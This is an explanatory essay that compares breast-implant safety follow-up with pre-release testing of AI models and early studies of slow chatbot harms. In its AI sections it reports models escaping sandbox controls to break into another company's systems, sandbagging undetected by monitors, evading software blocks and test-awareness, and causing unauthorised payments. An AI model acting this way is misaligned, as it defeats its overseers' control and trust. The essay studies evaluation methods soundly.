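FDA officials said post-approval studies should aim for a follow-up rate of 85%, according to Medical Xpress (2011). After three years, Mentor had data on fewer than 9,000 of the women with gel implants in its study and about 100 of the women in the comparison group. Allergan's two-year follow-up rate later rose to 71%, according to the FDA's *Allergan Natrelle*.

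The companies kept following a larger share of the women in the much smaller approval studies. Allergan was still following 66% of them after ten years, and Mentor 59% after nine, according to the FDA's *Mentor MemoryGel*. The companies had also enrolled in studies about 220,000 women who received gel implants under the restrictions of 1992 to 2006, but five years after surgery the follow-up rate was only 23% for Allergan and 16% for Mentor. Much of that loss must have happened before 2006, so it should have been a warning about the new plan.

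Women told the FDA and Mentor that they had moved, had chosen to stop or could not get into the study's website. The agency noticed that women with reconstructions stayed in the studies more often than women with cosmetic implants. It suggested that reconstruction patients saw doctors regularly anyway, while cosmetic patients lost interest once they had recovered from surgery. Some of the loss was avoidable, since the number of completed questionnaires doubled after Allergan improved its website and sent participants a new mailing.

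Diana Zuckerman, a longstanding critic of the implant studies, told Medical Xpress that manufacturers have no incentive to do required studies properly once a product is on sale. *MD Anderson Physicians Find Increase in Rare Diseases Among Women*, an article on an advocacy website, reports that several women said they had not dropped out but had stopped hearing from the researchers, and so never had a chance to report that they were ill. These individual accounts do not show how often this happened.

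Few women had the recommended scans either. Because some implants rupture without causing symptoms, the approved labelling recommended an MRI scan three years after surgery and every two years after that. *US FDA Breast Implant Postapproval Studies*, the 2018 analysis of almost 100,000 patients, found that fewer than 5% had long-term MRI surveillance.

The Large Studies are therefore a poor guide to how often implants rupture. In the approval studies, some women had scans on a fixed schedule. Among those with first-time cosmetic implants, 10.1% of women with Allergan's product had a rupture within ten years, and 13.6% of women with Mentor's had one within eight years. In some groups of Allergan's patients, up to 35% of ruptures caused no symptoms, and doctors would have missed most of these without a scan.

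### How missing women distort a result

Losing participants at random widens a study's confidence intervals but does not bias the relative risk. Bias arises when illness affects dropout differently in the two groups, and it can go in either direction.

In an invented study, researchers enrol 10,000 women with a device and 10,000 without, and 1% of the women without it develop a disease. The researchers keep in touch with 20% of the healthy women in both groups and 20% of the sick women without the device. The table shows two cases. In the first, the device is harmless, but sick women who have it are twice as likely to stay in the study (40%), perhaps because they suspect the device. In the second, the device doubles the risk of disease, but sick women who have it are half as likely to stay (10%), perhaps because they are too ill or have fallen out with their surgeon.

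| | Harmless device, sick women stay | Harmful device, sick women leave |
|---|---|---|
| True cases with the device | 100 of 10,000 | 200 of 10,000 |
| True cases without it | 100 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
| True relative risk | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Recorded cases with the device | 40 of 2,020 | 20 of 1,980 |
| Recorded cases without it | 20 of 2,000 | 20 of 2,000 |
| Recorded relative risk | 2.0 | 1.0 |

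The harmless device appears to double the risk, and the harmful one appears safe. Enrolling ten times as many women would narrow the confidence intervals without correcting these errors.

Better follow-up limits the first error more than the second. If researchers keep track of 90% of the women with a harmless device, they can overstate the risk by at most about 11%, even if every sick woman stays in the study. But the 1,000 missing women could still include all 100 who fell ill, so even a small loss can hide a harm when the disease is rare.

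Women who frequently saw doctors seem to have been more likely to stay in the implant studies, which would exaggerate the amount of disease. Losing the women who said the researchers had dropped them would have made disease look rarer. Nobody knows which error was larger. According to *Cochlear Implant Reliability*, patients with hearing implants who were lost to follow-up were also not a random subset, and ignoring them makes failures look rarer than they are.

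### How the FDA enforced its conditions

The FDA had ordered the Large Studies to investigate rare and slow harms, but five years later, in 2011, it still could not say much about those harms. It reported that the studies had shown no link with connective-tissue disease, but acknowledged that they "may not provide the data necessary to definitively answer questions about rare associations". The implants stayed on sale, and the FDA still concluded that there was reasonable assurance that they were safe, because women could make informed decisions about the well-known local complications.

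In August 2011 the FDA's outside advisers recommended smaller studies with more efficient methods. In January 2015 the agency allowed Mentor to collect only data on repeat operations from the women with gel implants, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mentor MemoryGel Post-Approval Study (MGPAS)*. Enrolment had begun in February 2007, so nobody in Mentor's Large Study could have provided even eight years of data on disease, let alone ten.

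That August, the FDA approved a smaller version of Allergan's study. The company would follow 2,000 of its original 41,342 women with gel implants, along with 245 with saline ones. It chose them from women who had completed every questionnaire for the first four years, according to the FDA's warning letter, *Allergan* (2020). This was a sensible way to find reliable participants, but it excluded women who had already dropped out, including any who did so because they were ill.

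The smaller study also could not serve the original purpose. Two thousand women followed for ten years contribute 20,000 person-years, in which researchers would expect about 0.3 cases of scleroderma at the rate that Gabriel and colleagues used. A study of that size can't detect a doubling of a disease that rare, although with good follow-up it is better for measuring common complications than a large study that has lost most of its participants.

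The FDA began sending warning letters about breast implant studies in March 2019. The first two concerned newer implants, not the Large Studies of 2006. Mentor had to enrol at least 750 women with its MemoryShape implant, approved in 2013, but had enrolled only 102 by December 2018, according to the FDA's *Mentor Worldwide LLC & Acclarent* (2019). Mentor (2019) replied publicly that two other studies had followed nearly 3,000 women with MemoryShape implants. A third manufacturer, Sientra, had a follow-up rate of 61%, according to the FDA. The agency's *Sientra Inc* (2019) notes that after three years, Sientra's rate was already below its target for the tenth year.

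Allergan received its letter in May 2020. Too few of the 2,000 women had attended the examination due four years after surgery, although the FDA had agreed to count any visit between the second and seventh years. The company had also failed to enrol the required 530 women with another model, the Style 410, by January 2017. It was still short when it recalled its textured implants in July 2019 and stopped enrolling. The ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, noted that the recalled implants were among those Allergan had not studied properly.

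The FDA had known about these problems for years. It raised concerns about Allergan's examinations in 2016 and about Mentor's enrolment in 2017, but continued to rate both studies "progress adequate" on its website. When the agency confirmed that rating for Mentor's study in May 2018, the company had reported only 40 women with the MemoryShape implant. Allergan's study kept the same rating until the day of the warning letter.

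In all three letters, the FDA threatened to withdraw approval. Mentor later made up its enrollment shortfall partly by enrolling women some time after their surgery, according to *Clinical Results of Mentor MemoryGel Xtra Breast Implants*, and the agency closed the case in May 2023. The FDA's *Breast Implant Postmarket Safety Information* gives no closing date for the letters to Allergan and Sientra and lists studies of all these implants as ongoing.

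Conditional approval gives patients a product before its long-term risks are known, because later studies are supposed to reveal them. If a company can keep selling the product without completing those studies, the approval is in practice unconditional. The FDA's main threat was to withdraw approval, but that threat was hard to use. Withdrawal would have taken the product away from surgeons and patients over missing data, without proof of harm, and it would not have brought back the women who had left the studies. A penalty that grew with each missed target would have been easier to apply.

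Weak enforcement also made later decisions harder. In March 2019 the FDA's advisers considered taking textured implants off the market, as other countries had done, but said they lacked the data to recommend it, according to *FDA Panel Recommends New Postmarket Requirements for Breast Implants* (Mulero, 2019). The recall came four months later. The missing data had counted in favour of leaving the implants on sale, although the manufacturers were responsible for collecting much of it.

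### What passive reporting can show

While the required studies were losing participants, the FDA also collected reports of individual problems. Companies and hospitals must report certain injuries and malfunctions, and doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. This passive reporting covers ordinary use over many years and can draw attention to a very unusual harm, as it helped to do with BIA-ALCL.

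The reports cannot show how common a problem is, because the FDA usually knows neither the number of cases nor the number of women exposed. A hundred reports in a year could mean a risk of 1 in 10,000 if a million women have the device and doctors report every case, or 1 in 100 if only 100,000 women have it and doctors report one case in ten. A rise in reports may also be due to publicity or a lawsuit rather than more cases.

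Many reports also lack basic facts. Of the 64 deaths from BIA-ALCL reported to the FDA by June 2024, 49 were reported without the time between the last implant and the diagnosis. Allergan had made the implants in 86% of the reported cases, but without sales figures nobody can tell how much riskier its products were. The FDA's approval order for Motiva, a newer implant, requires the manufacturer to report annual sales of each model to "serve as a denominator". This will help, although sales don't show exactly how many women were exposed, since most women receive two implants and some later have them removed.

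For more than a decade, the public could not see most of the reports about gel implants. Under a special programme, Allergan and Mentor could list well-known problems, such as ruptures and hardening, in a spreadsheet every three months. The FDA did not put these spreadsheets in its public database. Between November 2006 and the end of 2010, it received 16,681 reports in spreadsheets and 133 individual ones, so anyone who searched the database would have found fewer than 1% of the total.

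The programme had a reasonable purpose. The spreadsheets contained more detail than the standard form, and companies still had to report deaths and unusual events individually. The FDA published the totals in 2011. But outsiders could not examine the reports, and companies had to decide which problems counted as expected. In May 2019 the agency announced that it would require manufacturers to file full individual reports, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Declines to Ban Breast Implants, Will Require Full MDR Reporting* (2019).

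### Warnings and registers

The FDA has also changed what women learn before surgery. The 2006 conditions already required the companies to ensure patients received a brochure about the risks. But when Allergan surveyed surgeons in 2009, only 52% said they provided it during the consultation. In March 2021 Allergan applied to add a boxed warning and a patient decision checklist to its labelling, according to the FDA. That October the agency required both for all breast implants and restricted sales to providers who go through the checklist with each patient.

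A checklist is harder to overlook than a brochure, and a surgeon who skips it breaks a condition of sale. That should make women better informed, though no one has yet shown how much they understand or whether their decisions change. The checklist can cover only risks that someone has already found.

Registers are suited to finding new risks. They record every operation as it happens, so they do not depend on a company to recruit patients. The FDA helped surgeons set up two in the United States. One collects confirmed cases of BIA-ALCL. The other, the National Breast Implant Registry, was new in March 2019 and is meant to cover all implants, which would supply the missing figure for how many women have them. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons urged all plastic surgeons to take part in it and reported a suggestion that companies could run their required studies within it. Allergan's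 current owner, AbbVie, now lists such a study in its patient information.

Surgeons who are urged to take part may still not do so, and a partial register can be biased in the same way as a study that has lost participants. The Netherlands has had a national implant register since 2015, which includes women unless they object. This avoids much of the problem if hospitals submit their data.

Even a complete implant register will miss many illnesses if it records only operations. A woman who develops lupus will see a rheumatologist, not her surgeon. To detect her illness, researchers must link the register to medical records or disease registers.

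The best evidence for this approach comes from the Dutch studies of lymphoma and autoimmune disease, which took their cases from existing registers. Researchers have had less time to test the implant registers themselves. The American one has existed for only about as long as BIA-ALCL typically takes to appear.

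## What can testing before release show about an AI system?

When follow-up after approval fails, as it did with gel implants, patients and regulators have to rely on what the manufacturer learned beforehand. AI companies test a model before release (pre-deployment evaluation) and publish the results in reports called system cards.

Two leading companies issued system cards in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September. Anthropic released version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos in November, and the writer Mowshowitz quoted the new card's biology results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

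### What the companies test

The table shows how much testing lies behind four of the results. Astra's predecessor is a model called GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Subject of the test | Amount of testing | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological research (Mythos 5.2) | 16 participants in each of two scenarios | 16 hours | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
| Malicious instructions hidden in other content (Astra) | 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% success for attackers, against 27.0% with Sol |
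| Misbehaviour in coding work (Astra) | More than 54,000 simulated tasks | One task | About 53% fewer serious warnings than Sol |
| Emotional reliance (Astra) | Scored as a share of the model's replies | One extended simulated conversation | Better than Sol |

Companies first test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI concluded that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and released it with stronger safeguards.

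Short tests are good at finding abilities like this, because a model that can break into a system can do so on the day of the test, and one success shows that it has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a user with better tools or more patience may succeed later. The model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to do this, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing.

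Anthropic's biology trial tested how much Mythos 5.2 helped people. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would have taken 15 working days. These are judgements about what people could have done without the model, so they are less reliable than a measured comparison. Anthropic found that the model was very useful for reviewing literature but overestimated how novel its ideas were, and kept it classified below the next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold, and doubted that the method would catch a dangerous model in advance.

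OpenAI tested whether Astra would refuse harmful requests by using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. Some came from a fixed set about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Others came from automated attackers that changed tactics over several turns in response to Astra's answers. Astra passed these automated tests only if it withstood every attempt. OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol".

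Alignment tests examine whether a model keeps to what its developers and users intend. They became more urgent for OpenAI in July 2026, when one of its research models bypassed the controls keeping it off the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a news report from Japan's 日本時事新聞, describes the incident. OpenAI afterwards planted forbidden shortcuts around some very hard hacking problems. Sol made a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

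### Tests of mental health and emotional reliance

OpenAI has tested for emotional reliance since at least October 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI said the test checks whether the model produces content that violates its policies on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the share of replies that complied with these policies rose from 50% to 97% with the update, and outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 of the model's outputs on mental health.

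OpenAI tested Astra in longer conversations in which a simulated user replies to what the model writes. This can expose problems that appear only after many turns, which a single fixed prompt would miss. It also tested some conversations about self-harm and violence with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

Anthropic's mental-health tests concentrate on crises. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists tests on suicide and self-harm, and on disordered eating. Anthropic had earlier tested models in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, up from 56% for Opus 4.1.

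A poor test result does not necessarily delay a release. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it disclosed that some of the models' responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. Because testing found the problem in time, Anthropic had largely dealt with it by changing the standing instructions that a model receives on the company's own website, and it planned to address the problem in training later. But these instructions do not protect people who use a model through another company's product unless that company adds similar ones.

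### From 3,000 clean tests to a billion users

All these tests measure how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a company runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the true failure rate is probably below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it has 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them had one comparable conversation a week, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1.2 million failures a week. The true number may be far smaller, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that.

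More tests would lower the limit, and they are fairly cheap. At the list prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a conversation with roughly 750 words each way costs about 5 cents. The table uses that price and covers only the case where every test is clean.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a week still possible | Approximate cost |
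|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million | $140 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | $140,000 |
| 3.6 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 | $170 million |

These cost estimates are rough, because a company does not pay list price for its own model but does have to grade the answers, and long conversations cost more. A large AI company could still easily afford to increase its testing a thousandfold. Implant researchers could not do the same, because a study a thousand times the size of the Minnesota one would have needed 749,000 women with implants.

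The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If a company rewords each of ten harmful requests 300 times, it has 3,000 prompts but may have learned little more than it would have from ten separate tests. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A company can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

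A language model produces its answers partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They can estimate it by repeating the query many times, or use the model's internal probabilities to calculate how likely it is to write a particular harmful sentence. They can therefore measure the risk even for a query that has never produced a bad answer.

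Much of the danger at large scale comes from the few riskiest queries, and a larger batch will usually contain a riskier one. The method forecasts how quickly the maximum risk grows with batch size. If p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query in a batch of n, then −ln p tends to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten riskiest queries in their test set, using a transformed scale, and extend the line to larger batches.

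In a hypothetical example, the riskiest query in 100 has a probability p of about 1 in 9 million of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of about 1 in 3,000, so −ln p halves from 16 to 8. If it continues to halve with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 2 for the riskiest in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 55 and 1 in 7. A company that tried each of its 1,000 queries once would probably see nothing wrong, but one of its first 100,000 users could send a query that produces the behaviour about one time in seven.

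Small risks also add up across queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and generated 100,000 queries for each request to check their forecasts. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was that close 86% of the time in a set of misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000.

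A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as accurate if the true risk was 1 in 100. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. Underestimates would give a company false confidence, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts depend heavily on which queries happen to be in the test set, because only ten of them determine the line. They also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers learn from one another and change their methods, and ordinary users find new uses for a product. Within those limits, the method is an advance on counting failures. Implant researchers had no similar method, because they could not measure how close a healthy woman had come to developing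 scleroderma.

### How tests differ from ordinary use

Companies deliberately make many of their tests harder than ordinary use. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average conversations. It also runs many tests without the filters and monitors that protect the finished product. Both choices make the model look worse than it would in everyday use, which makes sense when the purpose is to find faults.

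Other differences can make a model look better. OpenAI tested how Astra would behave as a coding assistant by simulating its use on tasks from the company's own staff. Software engineers at an AI company are unlike the general public, and OpenAI cautions that the results are more informative about use inside the company than outside it. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

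Small changes in test conditions can greatly alter the result. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model blocked an action that Astra had requested, and Astra never tried to get around the block. In a similar test, the block came from an error message or a content restriction in the software Astra was using, and Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs. A company that ran only the first test could have reported a perfect score for respecting restrictions.

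The failure rate measured in a test can also depend as much on the model's instructions as on the model itself. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software and counted outcomes such as unauthorised payments and data leaks. Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, and in 8.0% with one. Astra's rate barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%.

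OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its card six days after releasing Astra, when it revised the section on alignment to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Astra had never attacked the planted shortcuts, but OpenAI wrote that two pieces of bait in unusually difficult hacking problems provide "limited evidence about other tasks". OpenAI was more careful here than the Institute of Medicine's committee was in 1999, when it treated a lack of evidence for an association as evidence against one. However, the card's opening summary states without qualification that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", and most readers will see only that statement.

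### What replies cannot show about people

A test before release can score only what a model writes or does. In OpenAI's test of emotional reliance, a reply fails if it breaks the company's policies against encouraging exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. A man might talk to a chatbot every evening for a year and gradually stop calling his friends without ever receiving a reply that breaks those policies. Each reply may be kind, accurate and suitable on its own, and the harm may come from having so many of them. Another user may receive several bad replies and come to no harm.

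A score of 97% therefore describes the model's replies. It does not mean that 3% of users become dependent or that 97% are safe. Better replies may well reduce dependence, and it is reasonable for a company to train its models to give them, but researchers have to study users to find out whether dependence falls. The tests for Astra used a simulated user, so they could not show any effect on a person's friendships, sleep or mood.

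Even ten million simulated conversations would not show how a year of use affects people, although they would give a very precise estimate of how often the model breaks the policy. This limitation is more severe than the one in the implant studies, which were too short to detect a slow harm but did observe women, whereas simulated conversations involve no real users.

Comparing each model with its predecessor also misses any harm that both are equally likely to cause, such as making people dependent on them. Mentor's and Allergan's large studies had the same flaw, because they compared gel implants with saline ones.

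### How many people, and for how long

The direct way to measure a slow harm is a trial in which some people use a system, others do not, and researchers count how many in each group develop a problem. Suppose that 2% of people develop it each year without the system and 3% with it. For a trial with 80% power at the usual significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

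n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the yearly risks in the two groups. With risks of 2% and 3%, the formula gives about 3,800 people per group, each followed for a year. The researchers would expect 76 cases in one group and 114 in the other.

If the system doubled the risk of a rarer problem, from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, the trial would need about 23,500 people per group. The risk rose by only half in the first example, but even with this larger relative increase, the researchers would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. Among a billion users, an increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean a million extra cases a year.

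Neither trial would be too large for a leading AI company. The first would need about 7,600 people in all, fewer than one in 150,000 of OpenAI's weekly users. The company would have to recruit extra people to allow for dropouts and find volunteers willing to go without the system for a year. If too few agreed, it could compare two versions of a product, for example one that limits long sessions and one that does not. That would measure the effect of the limit but not of using the product at all.

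Time is the greater obstacle. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after the date on the card for Fable 5.1. At that pace, about five newer versions would appear before a year-long trial that began with Fable 5.1 ended in September 2027. A company that held every model back for a year would be selling products several versions behind its competitors', so nobody is likely to complete such a trial before a release.

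The results would still have some value even though they concerned an older model. If people become dependent because a chatbot is available at any hour and always responds patiently, the next version will probably have the same effect. But if the cause is something new, such as a more convincing voice or a better memory of past conversations, a trial of the old version will not detect it. Similarly, the implant studies missed the lymphoma partly because most of the women in them had smooth implants, not the newer textured ones.

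A trial could also be shorter and measure an early sign of harm, such as how lonely people feel after a month. Researchers could then test several versions a year. But they would first need at least one long study to establish that the early sign predicts the later harm.

### Safety cases

Test results alone do not establish that a system is safe. Someone has to explain which results support which claim. One way to do this is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying safety cases to advanced AI, traces the method to industries where a failure can kill people or seriously damage property.

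OpenAI moved towards this method in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

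OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

A safety case has an advantage over a list of test scores because its authors must state what the scores are supposed to prove. If they claim that a model will not help a beginner make a nerve agent, they can cite jailbreak tests, tests of the filters, and trials with beginners. If they claim that a year of daily use does not make people more depressed, they must cite a study of people who used the system for a year, and a reader would quickly notice if they cited only simulated conversations.

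This works only if the safety case includes the claim about long-term use, and so far the method's advocates have concentrated on other dangers. The worked example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that deceive their developers. OpenAI's September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and how to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves. After release, the company's investigators search for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or copying its models, and for misbehaviour by the models. These searches would not find a user who slowly became isolated.

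OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders check its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Outside assessors reduce the worry that a company is judging its own work, which critics also raised about implant studies funded by manufacturers. But these assessors will examine the models and the company's controls, and a year-long study of users would be a separate project.

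## What is known about AI harms that develop slowly?

Researchers have started to follow AI users over weeks or months, though most of their trials have lasted eight weeks or less. They are looking for three kinds of harm. The first builds up in a user, such as dependence on a chatbot or a delusion that grows because the chatbot keeps agreeing with it. The second is the gradual loss of a skill that people stop practising once an AI system does the work. The third is visible only across a society, such as a fall in the value of human work or in people's control over their institutions.

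Each kind of slow harm needs a different kind of study. Researchers can look for dependence by comparing AI users with similar people who do not use AI. To detect a lost skill, they have to test users without AI. A harm to society also affects people who never use AI, so comparing them with users may not reveal it.

### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to one of nine ways of using ChatGPT. Participants typed to it, spoke to a version with a neutral manner or spoke to one with a more expressive manner, and they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The researchers asked for at least five minutes of use a day, and participants averaged 5.3.

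After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely than at the start but also spent slightly less time with other people. Neither change is strong evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because every group used it and, as the researchers pointed out, holidays or the season could have caused both changes. The trial could have missed even a large effect if all nine versions shared it.

The study was better suited to comparing versions of the chatbot. For the same amount of use, people who spoke to the chatbot ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, but this advantage faded with heavier use. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

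More worryingly, participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they had chosen how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

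A trial of this size also reveals little about rare harms. If four weeks of use caused a psychotic episode in one person in 1,000, the researchers would expect about one case among 981 people and would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid people to stop using chatbots because there was no chatbot-free group for comparison. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and blocked their access to more than 30 AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for two weeks and 319 to stop for only one day.

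Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The published figures imply a confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. This group also reported meeting more people in person and feeling better supported. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have asked an AI system.

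Stopping had no significant effect on mood, broader psychological well-being or time spent working. If the trial measured well-being about as precisely as loneliness, it could easily have missed a change of 0.1 standard deviations.

This study is better evidence than the studies of women who felt better after surgeons removed their implants, because it has a randomised comparison group. But it has a similar weakness, because participants knew what they had given up and rated their own loneliness. The researchers had the comparison group give up AI for a day partly to reduce this problem. Another weakness is that they recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most dependent users.

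Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. The response rate was 76% among those who had stopped for two weeks and 66% among the others. This uneven dropout may have biased the figure.

People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, which fits a harm that builds up. The benefit did not depend on how much they used ChatGPT each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time. But people who opened an account early may differ from later users in many other ways, and the researchers did not assign people to different lengths of use.

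*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. They found no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. When they checked four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

That last finding is a reason not to treat every regular user as an addict. The lack of an effect on loneliness is less informative, because with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has 80% power only for differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. That is four times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found, so the two trials are compatible.

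The longest study, described in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), lasted about a year. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. Only 439 participants (37%) completed the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically by estimating how likely each person was to return, but the correction works only if they correctly understood why people left.

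The survey also had no randomised comparison. People whose lives were getting worse may have kept their AI companions while happier people lost interest, and 108 of those who returned had stopped using chatbots altogether. With 439 people, the researchers could reliably detect a fairly weak correlation of about 0.13, but they could not have identified its cause just by surveying more people.

### Delusions and suicidal thoughts

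In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so those percentages correspond to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These are large numbers, but they do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. In any group of 800 million people, some will have psychosis or think about suicide, just as some of a million women with implants will develop lupus by coincidence. The estimates have no comparison group, and a weekly snapshot cannot show whether a user was getting better or worse, so they could not reveal even a large harmful effect.

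Detection errors also matter when the signs are this rare. If an automated system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The system would also miss anyone who hid their distress.

OpenAI published the estimates alongside its October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80%. That figure, too, measures replies, not users. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was working to keep its safeguards reliable during long conversations, where a delusion would have the most opportunity to grow.

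In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to grade 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. They called these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a person went on to believe or do.

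The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a belief in a government plot. It appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential for any kind of problem appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users said they had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Other users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers consider their figures a lower limit because many people would never return to the conversation to say what had happened.

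The study covered 1.5 million conversations, enough to measure even very rare problems precisely. It is weaker evidence about slow harms because it examined each conversation on its own and did not follow users from one to the next. The rate per conversation cannot show how many people are affected. If severe distortion were spread evenly, someone who had one conversation a day would have about a 24% chance of encountering it at least once in a year. If it were concentrated among a few vulnerable people, most users would never encounter it, but those few might encounter it every week.

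The grading was also approximate. Claude Opus 4.5, which did most of it, came within one level of a human grader more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

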